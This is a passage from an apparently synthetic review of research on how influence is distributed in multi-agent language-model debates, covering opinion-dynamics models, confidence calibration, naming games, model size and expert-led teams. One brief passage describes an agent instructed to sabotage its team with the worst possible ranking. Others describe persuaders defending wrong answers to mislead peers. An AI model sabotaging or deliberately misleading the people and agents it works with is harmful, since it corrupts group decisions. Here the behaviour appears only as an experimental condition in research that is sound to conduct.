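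However, the model has many adjustable numbers for the amount of data it fits. Five agents have five values of stubbornness, five of retention and 15 independent peer weights, for a total of 25 per question. A BBQ question has three options, so five agents over five rounds supply at most 50 independent probabilities to match. Fitting the model to the early rounds and predicting the later ones would be a harder test.

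### Which agents had the largest shares

A few agents in each group had most of the influence, and the fitted values differed widely from question to question. The agents also nearly always agreed by the last round. Bause and colleagues note that this is unexpected in a Friedkin-Johnsen model unless the agents have little or no stubbornness. In the three-agent example, the views settle at 0.26 and 0.36 instead of reaching a single value.

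When all the agents have low stubbornness, tiny differences between them determine their shares. If Agent 1 had a stubbornness of 0.02 and its peers 0.01, Agent 1's share would still be 0.50. Five rounds of debate are unlikely to reveal such a difference reliably. Bause and colleagues excluded the 4% of fitted cases in which the calculation was too unstable to give meaningful shares.

Within a group, the most stubborn agents had the most influence, partly because the formula multiplies each agent's share by its stubbornness. An agent with zero stubbornness has a share of zero as long as some peer is stubborn, however persuasive its messages are. The share also includes the agent's effect on its own final view, so in a group of five, an agent that never changes its view has a share of at least 0.2 even if it persuades nobody. The correlation therefore doesn't show that refusing to change one's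 mind persuades others. Bause and colleagues also calculated a narrower measure, the weight that peers give an agent in a single round, and this too was higher for confident agents.

They measure confidence by how concentrated an agent's initial probabilities are:

confidence = 1 − entropy ÷ log(number of options), where entropy = −Σ p log p

An agent that gives four planets 0.25 each has a confidence of 0, and one certain of Jupiter has a confidence of 1. An agent that gives Jupiter 0.7 and the other three planets 0.1 each has a confidence of 0.32. An agent split evenly between Jupiter and Saturn scores higher, 0.50, because it has ruled out two options. The measure can therefore be higher for an agent undecided between two answers than for one that clearly favors a single answer.

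Relative confidence is the agent's confidence divided by that of the second most confident agent in the group. It predicted influence better than absolute confidence did. This is plausible, since an agent with a confidence of 0.6 stands out among hesitant peers but not among confident ones. An agent's share of the outcome is also relative by definition, which gives a relative measure an advantage.

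Statistical models that used confidence, agreement with the group, instructions and competence explained about 70% of the variation in influence. They were 90% accurate at identifying whether an agent was the most influential, but always answering "no" would be right about 80% of the time, because one agent in five is the most influential.

Confident agents also kept their initial answers more often, whether or not they agreed with the majority. This pattern does not hold for comparisons between models. Agents on the smaller Qwen model were less confident than those on the other models but also less likely to give up a minority answer.

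An agent's role also affected its influence. Bause and colleagues attribute this to perceived confidence, meaning how confident an agent appears to its peers. (Cho and colleagues used the term for the probability an agent assigns to a peer's answer.) But the roles also changed what agents wrote. The careless student and the rookie were instructed to make mistakes, so their peers may have responded to poor reasoning.

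### Debate as a mixture of experts

If agents' shares of the outcome differ from question to question, a debate resembles a mixture of experts, a system in which a router sets how much each of several models counts for each input. Developers normally train the router on examples with known answers. Bause and colleagues argue that a debate weights its agents without such training, because agents give way to different peers on different questions.

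A debate could then beat any fixed set of weights only if it shifts influence towards agents that are likely to be right. Bause and colleagues compared the debates with a plain average of the initial probabilities and with a Friedkin-Johnsen model that used the same values for all questions, chosen for the best predictive performance. The table averages their accuracy figures over the three models and four types of instructions.

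| Questions | Plain average | Fixed weights | Debate | Debate beat fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 70.2% | 71.0% | 72.3% | 11 of 12 cases |
| BBQ | 88.2% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 5 of 12 cases |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.0% | 77.6% | 77.1% | 1 of 12 cases |

Varying the weights seems to have helped on MMLU-Pro, though the gain is small and many of the individual comparisons are within their margins of error. On CommonsenseQA, the debates did slightly worse than fixed weights. The agents' shares of the outcome may have varied there too, but not in line with which agents were right. The comparison has no self-reflection control, so some of the gain on MMLU-Pro may come from agents reconsidering their answers rather than from how they distributed influence.

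### When the confident agent should prevail

Bause and colleagues analyse the question with the Brier loss, which adds up the squared differences between an agent's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest). Lower is better. For any set of weights:

group's loss = weighted average of the agents' losses − diversity

Diversity measures how far the agents' probabilities lie from the group's average. Averaging different views cancels some of their errors, and a group that follows a single agent loses this benefit. Following confident agents therefore helps only if it lowers the average loss by more than it reduces diversity.

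Suppose that one of five agents is fairly sure of Jupiter, the correct answer, while the other four lean towards Saturn.

| | Jupiter | Saturn | Each other planet | Confidence | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident agent | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Each of the other four | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Equal average of all five | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.13 | – | 0.67 |

The five agents' average loss is 0.76, and diversity lowers the group's loss to 0.67. With equal weights, the group still chooses Saturn because four agents make the same mistake. If it follows the confident agent, it chooses Jupiter and its loss falls to 0.05. Bause and colleagues found debates like this with GPT-5.4 Mini, where the most confident agent was right and persuaded a mistaken majority.

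Now suppose that the probabilities are the same but Saturn is correct. Following the confident agent produces the wrong answer and a loss of 1.52, compared with 0.48 for the equal average. The probabilities don't distinguish this case from the previous one. If these are the only two possible cases, following the confident agent improves accuracy when that agent is right more than half the time, but it lowers the Brier loss only when the agent is right more than about 63% of the time, because the loss penalises confident errors heavily.

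Following the most confident agent helps most when its peers share an error, and does most harm when it alone is wrong. If the other four agents had no idea and gave each planet 0.25, the equal average would favour Jupiter anyway, so following the confident agent would make the group more certain without changing its answer.

### Whether confidence tracks accuracy

An agent is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To choose between agents by confidence, a group needs the more confident agent to be right more often, which is slightly different from calibration. If all agents overstated their confidence by the same amount, ranking them by confidence would still be useful.

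In the GPT-5.4 Mini debates, Bause and colleagues found that confident agents were also more competent. However, they define competence as the probability an agent assigns to the correct answer, which overlaps with their measure of confidence. If two agents both choose the correct answer, Jupiter, one with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.7, the first usually counts as both more confident and more competent. The correlation could therefore be high even if confidence did little to predict which of two conflicting answers is correct. Competence was less strongly related to influence than stubbornness was.

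Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, measured how well stated confidence separates right from wrong answers. Three GPT-5.5 Chat agents, in the roles of skeptic, advocate and domain expert, judged whether a text supported a claim. They answered alone, read one another's arguments and answered again, on 1,950 examples from six sets. A randomly chosen correct verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one 53.5% of the time in the first round and 60.6% in the second, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those between 0.6 and 0.7.

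Agents' confidence in the second round correlated at 0.69 with their confidence in the first, but at only 0.10 with being correct. An agent's confidence thus seems fairly stable during a debate and only weakly related to its accuracy. A group that followed its most confident member on such tasks would gain little. The agents' roles may have weakened the link between confidence and accuracy, since a skeptic and an advocate could differ in confidence because of their instructions.

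Debate can also raise confidence without adding evidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models argued opposite sides and estimated their own chances of winning before and after the debate. Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates should average 50%.

| Debate | Opening | Closing |
|---|---|---|
| Between different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Between copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
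| Between copies told that their chance was 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

Having sides to defend could have made these agents overconfident, but *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports a similar pattern in two reasoning models that were trying to agree on answers to causal questions. Their confidence never fell below 60%. It usually rose considerably when a model adopted its opponent's answer, and did not fall when a model defended its own. High confidence after a debate is therefore poor evidence that the group has found the right answer.

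Confident arguments in *CRAwDAD* also persuaded more often, though the paper leaves open whether the models responded to the stated confidence or to better arguments. Confident agents could still change their answers. In 577 cases, the first speaker was wrong with more than 90% confidence and the debate corrected it.

### Training agents to use confidence

If ordinary agents state their confidence badly, developers could train them to do it better. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach in what it calls confidence-modulated debate. Each agent gives its answer a confidence score from 0 to 10, which its peers see when they revise their own answers. Training rewarded agents for correct answers and for scores that matched their accuracy, both to make the scores more informative and to teach agents how much weight to give their peers' scores. A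 group can also use confidence without discussion, by giving confident answers more weight in a vote.

The method's theory starts from Choi and colleagues' belief model, in which agents add weight to each answer they read. Suppose an agent has a weight of 5 on each of Jupiter and Saturn and reads an answer from a peer with the same beliefs. If the answer adds a weight of 1 to the planet it names, Jupiter's probability becomes 6/11 or 5/11 with equal chance, so its average is still 0.5. A process whose expected value stays the same at each step, whatever its current value, is called a martingale.

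The calculation changes if more confident answers add more. If Jupiter is correct and correct answers add 0.8 while wrong ones add 0.4, the probability becomes 5.8/10.8 or 5/10.4, which average 0.509. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected belief in the correct answer rises over the rounds under these conditions, assuming that more confident answers are more often correct. If wrong answers came with more confidence, the same arithmetic would give an average of 0.491, and debate would make the agents worse.

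Zhu and colleagues tested groups of five agents over five rounds, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained on four sets of questions and tested on these plus GPQA and ARC-Challenge, the latter a set of science exam questions. In some versions, they made the starting answers more varied by drawing ten and picking five that differed as much as possible. The table gives the average accuracy over the six sets.

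| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Confidence-modulated debate | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied start, training without the confidence reward | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Varied start, confidence-modulated debate | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Confidence-modulated debate beat ordinary debate by 5.2 and 4.2 points, but its models also had extra training on similar questions. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where both groups started from varied answers and had learned to combine them. The confidence reward added 2.0 points for Qwen and just under one for Llama in that comparison. Zhu and colleagues' largest gains over a plain majority vote came on the two question sets left out of training, where Llama gained 6.2 points on GPQA and 5.0 on ARC-Challenge. Changes on the other sets ranged from −0.1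 to 1.6 points.

These results suggest that confidence can be useful once agents have learned to report and interpret it. They don't show that asking an untrained model for a confidence score would help, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that poor calibration could undo the benefit.

### How well the linear models fit elsewhere

DeGroot's model and Friedkin and Johnsen's are both linear, meaning that each new view is a weighted sum of other views. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a question without a correct answer: "What kind of person is Noah?" Five copies of a language model started with assigned opinions of Noah, a fictional person, that ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. They exchanged short messages for 20 rounds, and a separate program scored how positive each message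 was. In the Friedkin-Johnsen version, the prompt also reminded agents of their initial opinion.

The table shows each model's sum of squared errors. Estimated stubbornness comes from the Friedkin-Johnsen version and is the average over the five agents.

| Model | Error, DeGroot | Error, Friedkin-Johnsen | Stubbornness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
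| GPT-4o mini | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Mistral Large | 1.10 | 1.65 | 0.02 |

DeepSeek V3 followed both the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models closely, while Mistral Large fitted worst. He and colleagues suggest that Mistral Large combines its peers' opinions in some other way. The total errors are hard to compare between groups because almost any model will have a small error for a group whose scores barely change. The Friedkin-Johnsen errors are larger than the DeGroot errors, even though the DeGroot model is a special case of the Friedkin-Johnsen model, because the two sets of errors come from separate discussions with different prompts.

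He and colleagues also ran one discussion among all five models, which shows that fitted weights can be fragile. DeepSeek V3 gave Qwen2.5 a weight of 0.76 in the DeGroot version and zero in the Friedkin-Johnsen version. In the latter, three of the five agents had an estimated stubbornness of zero, GPT-4o mini had 0.001 and Mistral Large had 0.14. The share formula would therefore give Mistral Large more than 99% of the long-run outcome. That figure depends on estimates at the edge of the possible range, and He and colleagues warn that other starting opinions might produce other patterns.

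Fitting a model to a finished debate is easier than predicting a debate in advance. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, fixed the weights beforehand by telling 20 agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, how much to rely on their own opinion and on each neighbour's. The agents discussed topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds and converged about as fast as DeGroot's model predicted. But DeGroot's model correctly predicted whether they would end up for, neutral or against only 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Groups tended to drift towards particular positions, such as a negative view of Bitcoin, even when most agents had started on the other side.

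*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters changed their views in 73,080 exchanges in which an agent saw a peer's probability for a statement. A weighted average of the agents' views predicted single updates reasonably well but the group's final view badly. A small drift in each exchange can produce this pattern. If every exchange raises the group's average by half a percentage point, a prediction that ignores the drift is nearly right each time but 20 points off after 40 exchanges. Agents also sometimes moved away from a peer or ended up outside the range of all the views they had seen, which is impossible under a weighted average with positive weights. Adding a bias term to the linear model can account for a steady drift, but not for every response of this kind.

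Some drift may arise because agents see only one another's messages, not the beliefs behind them. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), messages from GPT-5.4 models exaggerated beliefs in both directions, those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated negative beliefs, and those from Llama 4 Scout shifted all beliefs downwards. In simulated groups without stubbornness, uneven distortions accumulated into a confident but wrong consensus. Stubborn groups stayed much closer to the expected result because each agent kept returning to its initial belief. Stubbornness can therefore protect a group from communication errors, although it can also preserve an individual agent's mistake.

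### What a good fit does not prove

Even a close fit does not show what caused an agent to change its answer. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, an agent can move away from its initial view only because of its peers. Self-reflection controls show that real agents also change their answers without seeing their peers' answers. If Agent 3 would have corrected itself anyway and Agent 1 happened to hold the correct answer, the correction counts as Agent 1's influence in the fitted model. This could make agents with correct answers look more influential than they are.

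The model also can't separate the influence of peers that give the same answers. If Agents 1 and 2 give identical probabilities in every round, the model fits Agent 3's answers equally well whether it attributes the influence to Agent 1, Agent 2 or both. In homogeneous groups, where copies of one language model often agree, estimates of each agent's share may therefore be much less certain than estimates of the group's overall behaviour.

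A linear model also cannot explain answers that no agent held at the start. If every agent initially gives an option zero probability, no amount of averaging will raise it. Yet in the arithmetic problem that Du and colleagues describe, three agents began with three different wrong numbers and all arrived at the correct one. The agents used one another's working to find a new answer, so it makes little sense to divide the outcome into shares of their initial views.

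The link between confidence and influence has a similar problem, because nobody assigned confidence at random in the debates that Bause and colleagues studied. A confident agent may also have had the better argument or more peers on its side, and either could explain why it prevailed. To isolate confidence, an experimenter would have to rerun the debate, changing how certain an agent sounds while keeping its answer and reasoning the same.

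## Whether larger and more capable models prevail

A larger language model usually answers more questions correctly than a smaller one from the same family, and it may also argue better and waver less. Any of these advantages could give it more influence in a mixed group. Because they tend to occur together, a strong model's win in a debate does not show which one mattered. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models settle on a meaningless word, which removed both correct answers and arguments.

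### The naming game

In a naming game, agents meet in pairs and pass on names they have heard until the whole group uses the same one. Minegishi and colleagues ran it as follows:

1. A group has 24 agents, eight each from a large, a medium and a small model of one family. Each agent may use three labels, which are random strings such as "fmhja", and remembers the last 20 labels it has heard.
2. Before the game, the experimenters fill each agent's memory with its model's own label. In the Claude group, for example, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 each start with a different label.
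3. The software picks a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker reads its memory and outputs one label.
4. The listener adds that label to its memory and drops the oldest one. The speaker's memory stays the same.
5. The software repeats steps 3 and 4 until the group agrees, or for at most 1,440 interactions.

Agents learn from the prompt only that both players are choosing a label for the same thing, with no mention of a reward or a goal of agreement. Speakers can't argue for a label, and listeners can't tell which model it came from.

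Minegishi and colleagues ran 108 games with each of seven model families: Claude 5, Gemini, Gemma 4, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.5. In every family, the strongest model's label won most often, followed by the medium model's and then the weakest model's. Gemma 4's 31-billion-parameter model won 78% of its games, compared with the 33% expected by chance. All the agents first took in one another's labels and then one label took over, so the winning model's agents did not simply hold on to theirs.

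In a simpler version, 12 agents running a larger model played 12 running a smaller one, with two labels and a memory of only six. The table shows how many of 48 games the larger model won.

| Larger and smaller model | Won by the larger model |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 E4B | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B and Qwen 3.5 35B | 83% |

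In the open model families, the larger model won more often when memories were longer. Qwen 2.5 32B beat the 14B version in 56% of games with a memory of six labels and in 92% with a memory of 40. GPT-5's lead over GPT-5 mini did not grow with longer memories.

The advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers mixed three models of similar size from different families. Gemma 4 31B won 39% of these games, Qwen 2.5 32B won 36% and Qwen 3.5 27B won 25%. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that a model dominates mainly when it is much larger, or more capable, than the others. But models of similar size can differ in capability, as two of these did. Their developers report MMLU-Pro scores of 85.2% for Gemma 4 31B and 69.0% for Qwen 2.5 32B, yet the two won about equally often.

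### Assertion strength

Every label enters a listener's memory in the same way, so a large model can gain an advantage only through what its agents say. An agent may say the majority label in its memory more often than that label's share of the memory. Minegishi and colleagues express this tendency as a number w, the assertion strength. Suppose an agent's memory holds 12 copies of one label and eight of another. At w = 0, the agent says the first label 60% of the time, in proportion to its memory. At 2.52, their estimate for the smallest Gemma 4 model, it does so 72% of the time, and at 3.44, their estimate for the largest, 77%.

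An agent with a high w therefore keeps repeating its initial label for longer as other labels enter its memory, so its peers receive that label more often. This resembles stubbornness in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, except that an agent in the naming game switches to another label once that label has the majority in its memory.

To describe the whole group, Minegishi and colleagues borrow the idea of energy from physics:

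E = −½ Σ w x²

Here x is a label's average share of what the agents say, w is the assertion strength of the model that brought the label, and the sum runs over the three labels. The group tends to move towards lower energy, much as a ball rolls downhill. When all agents say the same label, the energy is −w/2, so it is lowest for the strongest model's label. For Gemma 4, the three low points are −1.72, −1.59 and −1.26. Moving downhill gives each label this rate of growth:

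growth = x × (wx − Σ w x²)

A label's share grows if its weighted share, wx, is above the group's average, Σ w x². Each label starts with a share of one third, so the average is initially (3.44 + 3.19 + 2.52) ÷ 9 = 1.017.

| Label brought by | w | wx | Initial growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.44 | 1.147 | +0.043 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 3.19 | 1.063 | +0.016 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.52 | 0.840 | −0.059 |

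The 31B model's label grows fastest, at 4.3 percentage points per unit of time (roughly how long it takes to replace an agent's whole memory), and the smallest model's label shrinks. The medium model's label grows at first, then shrinks once the leading label's growth raises the average strength above the medium label's. If all three strengths were equal, no label would grow faster than another and chance would decide the game. Chance also matters in the real games, which is why the smallest models in the three open families still won 7% to 9% of them.

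The equation's predictions for each round correlated with the actual changes at 0.65 in the Gemma 4 games and at 0.55 and 0.57 in the two Qwen families. Because the researchers estimated the strengths from these same games, the correlations show that the account is consistent with them but not that it can predict new ones.

A more serious problem is that the equation ties each label to the model that introduced it. In the game, nothing about a label shows which model it came from, and agents of a large model will assert a small model's label once it fills their memories. The energy should fall as a group approaches agreement, but in games won by the smallest Qwen 3.5 model it fell in only 42% of rounds. Minegishi and colleagues tried a version in which each agent's strength applies to the label it is currently asserting. That version described these games better, but it gave all three labels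 equally deep energy minima, so it no longer explained which label wins.

They also suggest why larger models have higher assertion strengths. Larger models are generally better at in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt, and following the majority in one's memory could be a task of this kind. The experiments did not test this conjecture. The table compares the estimated strengths with the MMLU-Pro scores reported by the models' developers.

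| Family | Large: score, w | Medium: score, w | Small: score, w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 85.2%, 3.44 | 82.6%, 3.19 | 69.4%, 2.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 86.7%, 2.91 | 85.3%, 1.55 | 82.5%, 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 69.0%, 3.01 | 63.7%, 1.92 | 56.3%, 0.80 |

Assertion strength (w) rises with the score within each model family, but not between families. The smallest Qwen 3.5 model scores 13 points higher than the smallest Gemma 4 model but has less than a tenth of its assertion strength, so w is not a measure of general ability.

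### One large model against two small ones

Agents in a debate also give reasons, and a larger model may give better ones. In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) staged debates on five contested topics, including basic income and the death penalty. Debaters argued assigned sides over three turns. After each turn, a neutral agent running on GPT-4o chose the debater it found most persuasive.

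The debaters were small or old models by current standards. The pairs were GPT-4o-mini with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet with Claude 3 Haiku, and Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters with each other. "Large" means the larger model in a pair, so Qwen2.5-7B counted as large in one pair and small in another. The table averages the results from the large model arguing each side, to cancel out the neutral agent's own leanings.

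| Debaters | Turns in which the neutral agent sided with the large model |
|---|---|
| One large, one small | 67% |
| Two large, one small | 79% |
| One large, two small | 62% |

A single large model was more persuasive than two small ones. Model size had an effect size of 0.17 and numerical advantage had one of 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the factor explains all the variation.

When all three debaters ran on the same model, the neutral agent sided with the two debaters who agreed in about 63% of turns. Choi, Kim and colleagues interpret this as conformity to the majority. But an agent that picked a debater at random would side with the pair 67% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the neutral agent considered how many debaters held each position. The result for model size is more impressive, because an agent choosing at random would side with a lone large model in only a third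 of turns.

The neutral agent had no initial answer and was asked to judge persuasiveness. An agent that already holds a view may react differently.

### Reasoning that peers can see

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Disagreements in Reasoning*, tested whether seven models, ranging from o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to Llama 3 8B, could change one another's answers to exam questions and positions on contested claims. On the exam questions, the persuader had to defend a wrong option to an agent that had initially answered correctly.

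Weaker models were persuaded more often, and the persuader's ability made little difference. This fits Ko and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o opponents misled the Qwen agents less than Qwen2.5 14B opponents did.

Several of the models can write out a long chain of reasoning, called thinking, before they answer. Peers normally see only the answer and a short explanation. Turning thinking on made agents harder to persuade. On the exam questions, the share of agents persuaded fell by an average of 8 percentage points when the persuader's own thinking was hidden, and by 30 points when it was visible.

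Thinking helped the persuader only when the other agent could read it. Hidden thinking changed the persuader's success rate by −7 to +2 points, depending on the model. To find out why visible thinking helped, Zhao and colleagues varied the text that accompanied the persuader's message.

| Text added to the message | Agents persuaded |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8% |
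| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Mismatched thinking from another model | 32.4% |

They conclude that reasoning is persuasive because it is logically coherent. However, padding that contained no logic produced 16 of the 19.5 points gained by real thinking, which suggests otherwise. Content still mattered in one respect, because mismatched thinking made a message less persuasive than no thinking. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the claim that reasoning protects an agent from persuasion than to the claim that good reasoning persuades others.

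Stronger and weaker models also differed more in resistance than in persuasiveness in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), where agents worked on logic problems and sometimes faced a mistaken majority. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected such an error in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6%. However, teammates corrected themselves less often after arguments from GPT-5 mini (80%) than after arguments from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini (93%). The two models had different teammates, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-5 mini argued worse. The paper suggests that strong models are also better at following good arguments.

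### Groups that hold back their best member

Mixed groups often perform worse than their strongest member, though they should roughly match it if capable models resist persuasion and weaker ones yield. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn and Satija, 2025) found that debate can lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), Qwen3-4B judged answers correctly 87.8% of the time on its own, but the best mixed group, which added two weaker models, reached 84.5%. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that mixed groups only occasionally beat the best homogeneous group.

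*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) examined whether groups fail to recognise their best member or fail to follow it. It used three tasks from research on human teams: ranking 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the moon, doing the same after a fire at sea, and ranking four candidates for student president. Four agents, running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini or both, first answered alone and then talked for four rounds. A majority vote over their final answers decided the team's ranking.

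The researchers made one agent an expert by giving it information that the others lacked, such as specialists' explanations of how useful each item is. In some runs they also told the team who the expert was. The prompt instructed the others to adopt the expert's whole ranking, to depart from it only for clear reasons, and to avoid compromising or averaging. The table gives the ranking error, which is the sum of each item's distance, in places, from its correct position.

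| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Fire at sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Naming the expert made almost no difference in the two survival tasks and closed less than half of the gap in the third task. Teams of four experts did about as well as one expert, so discussion itself was not the problem. Teams with a named expert seem to have known whom to follow but not followed closely enough. According to earlier studies that Pappu and colleagues cite, human teams generally match their expert once they know who it is.

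The conversations suggest that compromise contributed to the shortfall. A language model sorted the agents' turns by type, and two human annotators checked a sample. In the moon and president tasks, teams did worse when the non-experts proposed more compromises (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69 with the shortfall) and when the expert conceded more (0.58 and 0.61). They did better when non-experts deferred. The patterns in the fire-at-sea task were similar but too weak to rule out chance. These are correlations, so a weak argument by the expert could have caused both the compromise and the poor result.

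Larger teams fell further behind their expert, as one would expect if each additional member dilutes the expert's view. The same dilution limits the harm a bad member can do. When the researchers told one agent to sabotage the team and gave it the worst possible ranking, the team's performance barely fell.

An automatic prompt search produced an instruction to copy the expert exactly. This instruction reduced the error on the moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, but the expert alone still did better, with an error of 13.6.

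### Two ways to measure the shortfall

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of four different models on 100 questions from each of several standard question sets. SimpleQA asks for short facts, HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) has very hard specialist questions, and MATH-500 has competition maths problems. For each question, they used the answer key to pick an agent that had answered correctly as the expert, so here the expert could change from one question to the next. In some runs, they told the team that this agent had the most expertise.

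| Questions | Vote without discussion | Team | Team, expert named | Best member | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83% | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 73% | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44% | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| HLE | 14% | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |

The paper's reported shortfall of 6.3% to 41.1% comes from teams that did not know which member was the expert, although according to the summary teams fall up to 41.1% short of their expert even when they know who it is. The shortfall is also measured against the last column, the score of a team that always picks a correct member if it has one, rather than the expert's score. On HLE, for example, it is (47.5 − 28) ÷ 47.5 = 41.1%. For teams that knew the expert, the same calculation gives 3.7% to 24.2%. These teams scored higher than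 their best single member on four of the five sets, though with 100 questions some of the differences could be due to chance.

Even without being told, teams came within two points of their best member on every set except MATH-500. On HLE, the clearest case, GPT-5 was right on 29% of questions and its three teammates on 12.5% to 15%. A vote without discussion scored 14%, since the weaker models could outvote GPT-5. Discussion raised the team's score to 28%, apparently because the strongest model prevailed.

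Two differences between the ranking tasks and the question sets may explain the contrast. A team can compromise on a ranking by moving an item to a middle position, but it can't choose an answer halfway between (A) and (B). The experts in the ranking tasks also had better information than their teammates but ran on the same kinds of models, so they were no more capable.

An expert can also have more influence than any other member of a group but too little to make the group's answer correct. Suppose an item belongs in second place, and the expert puts it there while three peers put it tenth. If the expert has an influence share of 0.4 and each peer has 0.2, the group's weighted average position is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8, almost five places too low. Evidence that strong members have more influence than others is therefore compatible with evidence that groups perform worse than their strongest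 members.

### When a mixed group beats its best member

A group can also do better than any of its members, but ordinary debate rarely achieves this. In a follow-up study, *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), teams learned how to organise their discussions. One team combined o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. After practice on 15 maths problems, o3-mini proposed changes to the roles, the order of the discussion and what each model should see. The researchers tested the proposals, kept up to ten strategies and made no further changes to them. For each new problem, the team ran every strategy, and o3-mini chose among the resulting solutions.

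Strategies could account for individual members' habits. For example, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes found cases that the others had missed but also made mistakes, so one strategy had o3-mini and Claude check its disputed reasoning without DeepSeek-V3 taking part.

The table shows the average accuracy of this team on five sets of maths and physics problems.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strongest member alone | 48.8% |
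| Ordinary debate | 52.7% |
| Three copies of o3-mini with the learned strategies | 56.0% |
| o3-mini alone, playing every role with similar compute | 58.7% |
| Perfect choice among the members' own answers | 59.0% |
| Mixed team with the learned strategies | 66.7% |

The mixed team scored higher than it would have by always picking the best of its members' independent answers, so it must have found some correct answers that no member had given alone. On one competition problem, all three models were wrong at first. o3-mini had the right method but miscounted, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, Claude checked it, and the team reached the correct answer, 3840.

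Extra attempts may account for part of this advantage, because the team could try up to ten strategies, while the perfect choice drew on one answer from each member. The comparison with o3-mini in every role is fairer in this respect. The mixed team scored 8 points higher than the o3-mini team on average, but the two tied on the hardest competition.

A second team, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1, worked on problems in science, general knowledge and logic. It scored 72.8%, compared with 65.9% for its strongest member and the 79.6% it would have scored by choosing a correct answer whenever a member had given one. The team had produced at least one correct solution to 87.9% of the problems, so it often failed to select a correct answer it already had.

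Pappu and colleagues explain the difference by demonstrability, a psychology term for how well a group can tell correct reasoning from incorrect. To measure this, they showed ten outside models a correct and an incorrect solution from the same team and counted how often the models picked the correct one. Across eight sets of problems, teams gained more over their strongest member when the correct solution was easier to identify (a rank correlation of 0.90). Eight sets are few, and the researchers did not vary demonstrability on the same problems, so some other feature of maths problems could be responsible.

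### Capability, correctness and consistency

The naming game shows that consistency can be enough to influence other agents, since no label was correct and no agent gave reasons. But this result may not fully apply to debates, where agents read arguments and can recognise good ones.

Correctness also mattered in *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), which fitted a model from the physics of magnets to groups of communicating agents. On questions with a correct answer, agents that currently held that answer had more influence in the fitted model than agents that held a wrong one. Some of this influence may actually be self-correction that the model misattributes to peers. In the ranking tasks, experts had better information, but their teammates could not easily verify it and moved only part of the way toward the experts' views. Correct answers seem to prevail most reliably when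 peers can check them.

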